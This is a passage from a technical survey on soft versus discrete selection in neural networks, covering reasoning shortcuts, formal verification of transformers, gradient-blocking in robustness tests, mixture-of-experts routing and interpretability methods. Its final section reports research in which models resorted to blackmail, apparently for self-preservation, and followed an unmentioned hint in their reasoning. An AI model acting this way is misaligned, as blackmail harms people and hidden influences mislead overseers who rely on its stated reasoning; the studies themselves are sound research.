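Researchers disagree about why the older methods are so overconfident. They usually predict each concept independently. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that this prevents a model from expressing uncertainty about certain combinations. The driving rule shows why. If the model gives a pedestrian probability $p$ and a red light probability $q$, the probability of stopping is

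$$1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

This equals 1 only if $p$ or $q$ is 1, so the model cannot assign probability 1 to stopping while leaving open which of the two is the reason. With both probabilities at 0.5, it would assign a 25% probability to driving on.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that the conclusions of earlier work by van Krieken came from a non-standard loss that leaves out negative examples. In the 2025 paper's experiments, assuming independence helped training because it stopped the network from settling on one possible explanation too early. The two positions are partly about different things, since the assumption may make learning easier but still rules out the kind of uncertainty that would warn a user about a shortcut.

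A network that learns the rule as well as the concepts can fit its training data in more unintended ways. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns the odd-or-even task from pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. It can reduce each digit to its parity (0 or 1) and subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs. An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, so the network fails on the one arrangement missing from its training data. The paper reports that remedies developed for fixed rules often fail when the rule is also learned.

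Labelling some of the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. Another is to train on several tasks whose rules treat the concepts differently. For the car, adding the ambulance's rule would penalize confusing pedestrians with red lights during training.

### What thresholding does to a learned mask

Masks can also serve as explanations of networks that have no modules or named concepts. The user trains a mask $m$ over the inputs to find a small part that is enough to preserve the network's output:

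$$\min_{m}\; \mathrm{loss}\big(f(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot x'),\, f(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $x'$ is a reference input and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping more of the input. Circuit discovery applies the same idea to internal components, such as attention heads, to find a subset that produces a particular behaviour. The mask has to be soft for gradient descent, so the user normally applies a threshold at the end to get a list of the parts kept.

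The list may not reproduce what the soft mask did. Suppose component A adds 10 to a result and component B subtracts 5, so the network returns 5. To explain this, a mask should keep both. But keeping half of A and none of B also gives 5, and its penalty is only a quarter as large:

| Mask on A | Mask on B | Result | Size of mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
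| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training favors the mask in the second row, which reproduces the output perfectly and suggests that B is irrelevant. Hardening this mask gives one of the last two rows, depending on the threshold, and both are wrong. The fraction on A substitutes for B, much as the smoke score substituted for the heat score. No threshold can fix this, because the soft mask contains no sign that B matters.

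A user can detect whether a soft mask depends on fractional values by running the network again with the hard mask and comparing the output with the original. Reporting only the soft mask's performance would hide this dependence. Training with hard masks from the start, for example with the straight-through estimator, avoids rewarding fractional values.

This check needs no human annotation, because the original network provides the standard. But it shows only that the parts in the list are sufficient to produce the output. A researcher who calls one of them "the component that finds subjects" needs separate evidence for that name.

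### Where the human standard comes from

Testing a name requires someone to decide what the correct output would be, and the result depends on those decisions. Subramanian and colleagues combined the same image annotations in several ways:

| How the scores are combined | Layer-count | Graph-count, both remedies | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
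| All examples pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over module runs | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, near misses not penalised | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The improved network does better every time, so the ranking is reliable. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since it ranges from 0.16 to 0.37.

Some low scores may also arise because the objects are hard to annotate. Water, grass and ground do not fit neatly into boxes, and small objects such as tongues are hard to mark precisely. The best network's score for "find" was 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data. The name is therefore fairly accurate for dogs and almost meaningless for safety pins, a difference hidden by an average over all objects.

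The human program can also be questionable. For a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue extended, the reference program contained redundant steps that used a module in an unintended way. A network could reasonably solve such an example differently. Low agreement is then enough to reject the human program as an explanation of the network, but it does not show that the network's reasoning is bad.

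When a network learns its concepts without labels, people must name them afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any set of concepts that matches the intended one after reordering and one-to-one renaming, as long as the rule changes to match. A network that uses the symbol 3 for every seven and 7 for every three would pass this test if its addition rule swapped the two symbols as well. A network that reduces the ten digits to odd and even would fail, because renaming can't recover the lost distinctions.

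Names also matter when proving properties of a network. Marconato and colleagues give the example of verifying that a car always stops for pedestrians. If a trained concept network defines "pedestrian", the proof covers only what that network labels as a pedestrian, which may exclude some people in the road.

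## Formal verification of soft and discrete components

Testing covers only the inputs in the test set, whereas a formal verifier proves a property of the network's output for every input in a specified set, which is usually infinite. The set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 0.01 at each pixel, and the property might be that the predicted class stays the same. The proof applies to one exact function, so a proof about a soft network does not automatically hold for its hardened version.

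### Propagating bounds and splitting into cases

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and computes a range for the result of each operation in turn, up to the output. The simplest form is interval arithmetic. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 3 and 5, then $x + y$ lies between 4 and 7. More precise methods such as CROWN replace the fixed lower and upper limits with linear functions of the inputs, which preserve some of the relations between quantities.

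The computed range always contains the true one but may be wider. If the whole computed range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If part of it doesn't, the apparent violation may be a false alarm that no real input produces.

Case splitting avoids false alarms by dividing the problem into cases that are simple enough to treat exactly. A ReLU unit, for example, either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, and each case is linear. The verifier writes the network and the opposite of the desired property as constraints, then gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Any solution is a real counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. This always settles the question eventually, but it can take too long because the number of cases grows exponentially. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey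 of verification methods, counts $2^n$ cases for a network with $n$ ReLU units.

### Two operators, two certificates

Suppose one operator returns 2 and another returns 10. Let $d$ be the second operator's score minus the first's, and suppose bound propagation has shown that $d$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 for every question vector in the set. The soft network's answer is

$$2 + \frac{8}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

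This rises with $d$, so the two ends of the range give the lowest and highest answers, 5.60 and 6.40. The hardened network answers 2 when $d$ is negative and 10 when it is positive. If both signs occur in the set, the two versions have almost opposite properties:

| Property | Soft network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 5 and 7 | always true | never true |
| The answer is 2 or 10 | never true | always true |
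| The answer varies by less than 1 across the set | true | false |
| The answer is between 2 and 10 | always true | always true |

The last property holds for both versions because an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it combines. A bound that covers every operator's output therefore applies to both, but it is often too wide to be useful.

The soft and hardened networks can disagree even when the same operator always has the larger weight. If $d$ lies between −0.4 and −0.1, the hardened network always outputs 2, while the soft network outputs between 5.21 and 5.80. To transfer a certificate from one network to the other, a verifier must also prove that the selected operator's weight is much larger than the other's. For example, if $d$ never rises above −5, the second operator's weight is at most 0.0067 and the two outputs differ by at most 0.054. In a longer program, the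 verifier must also bound the effect of this difference on later steps.

### Why softmax and products loosen the bounds

Interval arithmetic would overestimate the true range of 5.60 to 6.40. It would first compute that each operator's weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, then combine the two ranges as if they were unrelated. The lowest answer would be 2 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.45 = 5.40 and the highest 6.60. This range is 50% wider than the true one because it allows weights that do not sum to one.

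*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes this error. The method assumes the verifier has an interval for each score and a fixed output for each option. The average is lowest when the options with the smallest outputs have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. Once the options are sorted by output, the verifier only has to find the dividing point, so $K$ options require $K + 1$ checks instead of $2^K$. For Neural Programmer's 15 operators, that is 16 checks instead of 32,768. If each score in the two-operator example lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the method gives exact bounds of 5.60 and 6.40 on the average.

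They also prove that no method can do better from score intervals alone. However, the intervals don't capture how the scores are related. If both scores always rise and fall together, $d$ stays at zero and the soft answer is always 6, but the separate intervals still allow 5.60 to 6.40.

Products of uncertain quantities cause a similar loss. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic places $x(1 - x)$ between 0.16 and 0.36, but its true range is 0.24 to 0.25. Neural Programmer multiplies operator weights, column weights and mask entries, all of which can depend on the question. Transformers multiply a query vector from one position by key vectors from others to get attention scores, then multiply the resulting weights by value vectors.

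In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, a single-author preprint, Ataei (2026) proves that the products inside the scores are the main obstacle. When the query and keys can both vary, each coordinate within its own interval, finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens (words or pieces of words), so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. The exact worst case can be computed efficiently if the query is fixed. It can also be computed efficiently if each token can only be replaced by one from a short list, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the length of the text.

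Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, by contrast, attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax attention. The two positions are closer than they appear, because some looseness remains even when they treat softmax exactly, partly because they ignore connections among scores and between scores and values.

Bounds can also be loose because bounding one operation at a time adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates and the length of its total change is limited. Any one coordinate could change by the full limit, but they cannot all do so at once. For the variance calculation inside the normalisation layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model, Ataei finds that treating the coordinates separately overstates the second-order change by a factor of 767.

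*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the linear bounds on products. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $xy \le x$ and $xy \le y$. At $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.1$, the product is 0.09, so the second bound is nearly exact and the first is far too high. At $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.9$, the reverse is true. An earlier method always used the same bound. Liu and colleagues use the weighted average $(1 - \alpha)x + \alpha y$ and adjust $\alpha$ by gradient descent to improve the final certificate. Soft selection is harmless here because a weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound.

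### What transformer verifiers can handle

These three studies cover small networks or isolated parts of larger ones:

| Study | What it verified | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | small attention networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s | every pixel, by up to 0.03 | certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, against 20.3% with CROWN |
| Liu and colleagues | sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, including TinyBERT | the vector of one word | certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did |
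| Ataei | single attention heads of GPT-2 small | the vectors of 5 to 13 tokens, each by 0.1% to 2% of its length | typical error of 0.9% to 21% of the output's true range of movement |

The image result depends heavily on the task. With all ten digits and the same pixel changes, the certified share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested a network with a complete transformer block on pictures of clothing. The network classified 70.8% of them correctly. With pixel changes of up to 0.02, their method raised the share that was both correct and certified from 5.6% to 14.0%.

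Liu and colleagues' more precise method took 11 to 16 minutes on average to find the largest certifiable change for a six-layer network, compared with about ten seconds for the earlier method. A faster version, which chooses between the two bounds by a simple rule, took only slightly longer than the earlier method but was usually less precise. Each certificate covers a region around one word's vector, so it covers replacing that word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the region.

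For the GPT-2 heads, Ataei compared the new method with CROWN on the first five tokens of each text. With changes of 1%, the new method's typical error was 10% of the output's true range of movement, while CROWN's was 217%. CROWN took at most about 0.02 seconds, while the new method took 22 seconds, and more than six minutes with 13 tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 such heads. The bounds apply to one head at a time, so they do not certify the model's next word.

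A head that attends almost entirely to one token is much easier to certify, because the possible error shrinks exponentially as the top score's lead over the others grows. A large lead would also let a proof carry over from soft attention to hard attention. But Ataei could certify a dominant token in only two of 6,480 combinations of head, text, position and size of change. A verifier therefore cannot rely on near-hard selection in this model, even when the allowed changes are small.

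### Exact cases and how they multiply

Hard selection removes the mixtures. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier for a hardened selector only has to establish which score is highest. If the table is fixed, each possible program then gives one exact answer, which the verifier can find by running the program.

The number of possible programs makes verification difficult. With 15 operators and 10 columns, Neural Programmer has 150 operator-column combinations at each step and $150^4$, or about 506 million, sequences of choices over four steps. Six of the operators ignore the column, so only 96 combinations per step compute different things, which leaves about 85 million distinct programs. But a verifier cannot simply merge the duplicates, because the history network receives the chosen column even when the operator ignores it.

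Bound propagation can rule out most of these cases in advance. If it proves which operator and column score highest at each step, only one program remains. If two options remain for each of the eight selections, there are at most $2^8 = 256$ programs. Each choice changes the state from which the selector computes its next scores, so the verifier has to recompute the bounds in every branch.

This combination, called branch and bound, can settle questions that bound propagation alone cannot, but only if it finishes. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to ten minutes per case on small attention networks. In one setting it certified 50.0% of cases, while their incomplete method certified 62.5%, taking less than a tenth of a second per case.

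Fixed operators also allow some proofs without any search. Neural Programmer's selector does not receive the order of the rows, so reordering a table leaves the hardened program unchanged. If that program is reset, reset, argmax (gold), print (nation), it returns the same answer for every row order by the definition of argmax, provided no two nations tie. The soft network lacks this guarantee even when argmax has the largest weight, because any remaining weight on `first` makes the mask depend on row order.

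### Networks joined to logical rules

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify systems in which neural networks recognise concepts and fixed rules then compute a probability from them. One of their examples uses two networks that process the same dashcam image. The first detects red lights and cars in front, and the second chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the vehicle to brake for a red light or a car, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the outputs satisfy the rules is

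$$(1 - p_{car})(1 - p_{red})\,p_{accelerate} + p_{brake}$$

Because this formula contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the team can attach it to the networks and use an existing verifier on the whole system. Bound propagation still loses information where the networks meet the formula. Suppose the braking probability lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and the probabilities of a red light and a car each lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Since the two actions' probabilities sum to one, the true result lies between 0.66 and 0.93. Treating the actions as unrelated gives a wider range, from 0.62 to 1.00.

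Even after this separation, finding the exact range of a complicated formula can require checking every combination of lowest and highest inputs, which means $2^n$ combinations for $n$ inputs. Manginas and colleagues compared plain bound propagation with a hybrid that uses a solver for the rules. The task was to add several handwritten digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.001:

| Digits added | Certified by bound propagation | Certified by the hybrid |
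|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Treating the rules exactly certifies very little extra and becomes impractical as the problem grows. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid could not verify a single sum of five or six digits in 72 hours, while bound propagation finished every experiment. Marabou, a well-known solver-based verifier, did not support softmax and could not run on the full system. Verifying the digit classifier alone took it 314 seconds per image.

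For the driving task, the team used real dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels and two six-layer networks. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image. It certified 82.6% of the test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the certified changes are all smaller than the smallest brightness step an ordinary digital image can record, which is about 0.004.

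The driving certificate also has a soft and a hard version. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if the probability of satisfying the rules stays above 0.5. Suppose the networks assign probabilities of 0.6 to a red light, 0 to a car, 0.45 to braking and 0.55 to accelerating. The rules then hold with probability 0.67, so this output passes. But if the vehicle takes the likelier option for each output, it detects a red light and accelerates, which breaks the rules. Conversely, with probabilities of 0.4 for a red light, 0.4 for a car and 0.9 for accelerating, the discrete outputs obey the rules, but the probability of satisfying them is only 0.42, so this output fails.

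### Proofs about logic gate networks

A hardened logic gate network is already a Boolean circuit, so a SAT solver can work with it directly, without approximating softmax or products. The solver searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A gate that computes $c = a \text{ AND } b$, for instance, becomes three conditions: if $c$ is 1 then $a$ is 1, if $c$ is 1 then $b$ is 1, and if $a$ and $b$ are both 1 then $c$ is 1.

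*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove properties of all possible inputs, whereas the transformer studies cover only inputs near particular examples. The encoding contains two copies of the same network, and the solver looks for two similar inputs that the network assigns to different classes, with confidence in the first prediction above a threshold $\kappa$. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the votes in the last layer. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, every prediction with confidence above $\kappa$ is robust.

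The same method can check a form of fairness by comparing two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity. A proof means that changing this attribute alone never changes a sufficiently confident prediction. It does not rule out indirect discrimination through features correlated with ethnicity.

The team trained networks on five tabular datasets about credit, income, law school and criminal justice. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and the team searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which its fairness property holds. The searches finished within the eight-hour limit for every dataset except German Credit, where most networks with more than 100 gates per layer ran out of time. Individual queries could be much faster. For one of the largest networks on the criminal justice data, every fairness query took less than ten seconds.

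The size of the final layer had the greatest effect on verification time. On the Adult income dataset, enlarging the earlier layers added little time, but enlarging the final layer added a lot, presumably because the solver has to compare more votes. The larger final layer also gave better accuracy, at 83.4% compared with 82.6% for a network with only the earlier layers enlarged.

A guarantee that covers only predictions above a high confidence threshold, such as 99%, is trivially true if the network never reaches that threshold. Kresse and colleagues therefore checked whether any input could reach the reported confidence. Such inputs existed for fairness. In the robustness tests on Adult, none existed when the team allowed the largest changes to numerical features, so those guarantees covered no predictions.

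These proofs apply to the hardened network, the version people would use. Their main limitation is the size of the networks, the largest of which has about 900 gates, compared with 384,000 in the plain image networks of Yousefi and colleagues. This scale is closer to that of older work on binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a SAT-based method that handled networks with hundreds of neurons on handwritten digits.

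### Robustness tests and blocked gradients

When researchers cannot prove that a network is robust, they test it with attacks, which search the allowed inputs for one that changes the network's answer. Finding such an input proves that the network is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed an input that changes the answer.

Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a discrete step blocks this gradient. In the two-operator example, suppose $d$ is −0.05. The hardened network outputs 2, and raising $d$ by slightly more than 0.05 would change the output to 10. But the slope at −0.05 is zero, so the attack does not find this change. The test would then wrongly indicate that the network is robust.

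*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this failure in defences against adversarial attacks. Some designers add non-differentiable steps on purpose, while others introduce them by accident. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defences, warns that the problem also affects differentiable layers whose gradients are too close to zero to be useful. A softmax at very low temperature is an example. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one warning sign is that attacks without access to gradients succeed where gradient-based attacks fail.

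The standard remedy is to run the original discrete step in the attack's forward pass and use the slope of a similar smooth function in the backward pass, much as the straight-through estimator does in training. For the two operators, soft selection is a natural choice of smooth function. Its answer rises from 5.90 at $d = -0.05$ to 6.10 at $d = 0.05$, so its slope gives the attack a direction in which to change $d$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) stresses keeping the original step in the forward pass, because the attack may be much less effective without it. A test that used soft selection in both passes would measure a change of 0.20 and miss the jump from 2 to 10.

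The substitute makes the test stronger but can still point in the wrong direction, as soft selection did in training when it favoured `first` over `argmax` on a sorted table. Testers can avoid gradients when the set of inputs is small. If four words in a question each have five acceptable versions, there are $5^4 = 625$ possible questions, and running the hardened network on all of them proves the result for those questions only. With ten such words, there are nearly ten million questions.

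## Expert routing, sampled tokens and tool calls in large language models

Large language models mix discrete and continuous steps in several places. Many send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, reasoning models write out sampled tokens before they answer, and agents call external programs. These models are far too large for verifiers to handle, so the evidence comes from measuring and altering them as they run.

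### How a mixture-of-experts layer selects

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a score $s_i$ for each expert. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores and applies softmax to those scores alone. If $I_i$ is 1 for a chosen expert and 0 for any other, and $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output, the layer computes

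$$y = \sum_i g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{I_i \exp(s_i)}{\sum_j I_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The router makes a discrete choice of experts and gives the chosen ones continuous weights. Gradients reach the router through these weights, but the choice itself is not differentiable.

The output jumps when two experts change places at the cutoff. Suppose $K = 2$ and experts A, B and C have scores of 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000. A gets a weight of 0.73 and B gets 0.27. If a rounding error adds 0.002 to C's score, C replaces B, and more than a quarter of the mixture comes from a different expert. With soft selection over all three experts, the same error would barely change the output.

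### When two programs route the same token differently

Such rounding errors are common in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one software package and compute the gradients with another. Both packages use the same weights and formulas, but they add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ.

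Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one package, then ran the same text through the other. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

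Most of these swaps hardly changed the model's predictions. The KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, averaged 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, in which every token passes through the same network. However, tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model. A list of the experts that processed a token is a fragile explanation of the output because the list can change while the output stays almost the same.

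In reinforcement learning, the mismatch means that training can adjust experts that did not help produce the answer. The team's remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training. Their softmax weights are still recomputed during training, so gradients still flow. The table compares replay with no correction and with a method that reweights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a limit. Brackets show the training step at which a run collapsed.

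| Model and task | No correction | Reweighting | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuned, mathematics | 62.2 (step 60) | 66.2 (step 105) | 71.8 |
| Qwen3, base, mathematics | 61.7 (step 105) | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, software engineering | 31.8 (step 90) | not reported | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6 (step 100) | not reported | 26.4 |

The mathematics scores are the highest that a single run reached at any checkpoint, so a difference of 1.5 points means little. The collapses are stronger evidence. In the first run in the table, more than 10% of tokens had probabilities that differed more than twofold after step 60. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Replay slowed training by only about 3%.

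Other developers have since adopted the method. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning. *T1* (2026) applies replay to an agent that works in a computer terminal, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, replays routing across entire multi-turn conversations. The record stores one integer for each expert chosen at each layer for each token. For 30,000 tokens, 48 layers and 8 chosen experts per layer, this is about 11.5 million integers, or 46 megabytes. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead gives less weight to tokens whose routing has drifted. This also improved training, but reducing the weights too far removed useful signal.

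### Whether experts have readable roles

If each expert had a clear role, the router's choices could be read much like a program in Neural Programmer. Recent studies disagree about how clear the experts' roles are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts respond to fewer unrelated things than the corresponding layers of dense models. After labelling hundreds of experts automatically and testing the labels, it concludes that experts often specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in individual tokens.

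*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) takes the opposing view, that models rely on a "standing committee" of experts whatever the subject. It also cites earlier findings that single experts often have several unrelated roles and that routing matches human subject categories only weakly. The two positions are partly compatible. An expert that handled closing brackets, for example, would be active in computer code, legal texts and mathematics, so a study that sorted texts by subject would miss the specialisation evident from the expert's task.

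*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "latents" from a very large set, which people can often interpret. In every layer, more than half of about a million latents had a single dominant expert. This suggests that the experts divide the work, but not that each has a single role. In a layer with 128 experts, half a million latents would average about 4,000 per expert, and a short label would describe an expert accurately only if its latents had something in common.

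### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

Attention is soft selection over positions in the text, so a complete explanation must cover both the information a position supplies and the weight it receives. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method that explains only the information. The method replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a large set of features that are easier to interpret, such as one for the word "Sally". An attribution graph then shows how active features contribute to later features and to the next token.

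The method keeps the attention weights, and the denominators in the normalisation layers, at the values they had on the prompt under study. It also adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original computation. With these values fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of earlier features. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

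where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all linear paths between the two. The contributions add up exactly to the input of $t$, so there is no integral to approximate.

Freezing the attention weights leaves out everything that influenced them. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens that would contribute 10 and 2 at full weight. Its output is 9.2, and the frozen graph attributes 9.0 to the first token and 0.2 to the second. If a word in the question caused the 0.9, the graph omits that effect, even though reversing the two weights would reduce the output to 2.8. The equivalent in Neural Programmer would be to explain an answer by the operators' outputs and take the operator weights as given.

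Sometimes the attention weights are what needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

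### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, an overlapping team filled in part of the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score, the product of a query vector from the attending position and a key vector from the position attended to. If the query position has features with activations $a_i$ and vectors $u_i$, and the key position has features with activations $b_j$ and vectors $v_j$, the score is

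$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum gives the contribution of one pair of features. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers examine the largest. They also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each connection in the graph.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. The team tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to other options. But they could not determine how the model computes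 the "correct answer" features, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana was a given colour, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour matched and others if it did not. Unexpectedly, the model did not seem to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' inputs changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

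This method explains scores, but each position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. With only one other position, a score of 4 gives a weight of 0.88 if the other score is 2, but only 0.12 if it is 6. A full explanation of why a head attended to one word therefore needs to cover the other words' scores too. Kamath and colleagues can list those scores, but they have to search by hand for the ones that matter. Their version of the graph also no longer treats the feed-forward layers linearly, so its explanations may apply only very close to the prompt under study.

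Other researchers are looking for more compact descriptions of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components, and attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) approximates a head's behaviour with symbolic rules that match patterns in the text, such as one feature followed later by another. These rules resemble programs, but their outputs are still combined in a weighted sum.

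The Claude results come from a developer's study of its own closed model, while Ma and colleagues measured routing only in open models. Neither set of results shows how common the same behaviour is in the other kind of model.

### Resampling steps of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It samples each token from a probability distribution and feeds that token back as input. No gradient passes through a sampled token, so researchers test how the answer depends on the written reasoning by changing part of it, letting the model continue and measuring how often the answer changes.

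Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this one sentence at a time. They used an open model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence $S_i$, the model wrote 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. The team kept only the replacements $T_i$ that differed in meaning from $S_i$, and compared the two sets of final answers:

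$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A'$ is the answer after a replacement and $A$ is the answer after the original sentence. If the model is right 30% of the time after a replacement and 80% after the original, the importance is 0.58. The measure gives the size of the change but not its direction.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit usually takes four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model begins with 20. At sentence 13, it starts to convert the number to decimal, and from then on many more of its continuations reach 19. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, does not detect the importance of sentence 13, because that sentence sets up the calculation but does not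 complete it.

More generally, stopping the model makes calculations look most important, while resampling makes sentences that state a plan or express doubt look more important. Resampling is better for finding where the reasoning changed course, but it takes much more computation. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 continuations per sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per solution.

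Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a method that blocks attention to one sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The two methods agreed weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Resampling includes indirect effects, so the methods measure slightly different things, but the result still gives only modest support to either.

Another difficulty is that a model can write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They tested four open models in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on what the models did (a KL divergence of 0.001 to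 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

This is evidence that the written statements about survival did not cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that the model had no such motive, because an influence can affect reasoning without appearing in the text. In an example from the same paper, the researchers added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions and selected 40 cases in which an open model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied growing portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

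Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with a hint. However, they selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and any reasoning that leads to that answer is likely to push a reader towards it. Comparing it with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would separate the hint's effect from the effect of this selection.

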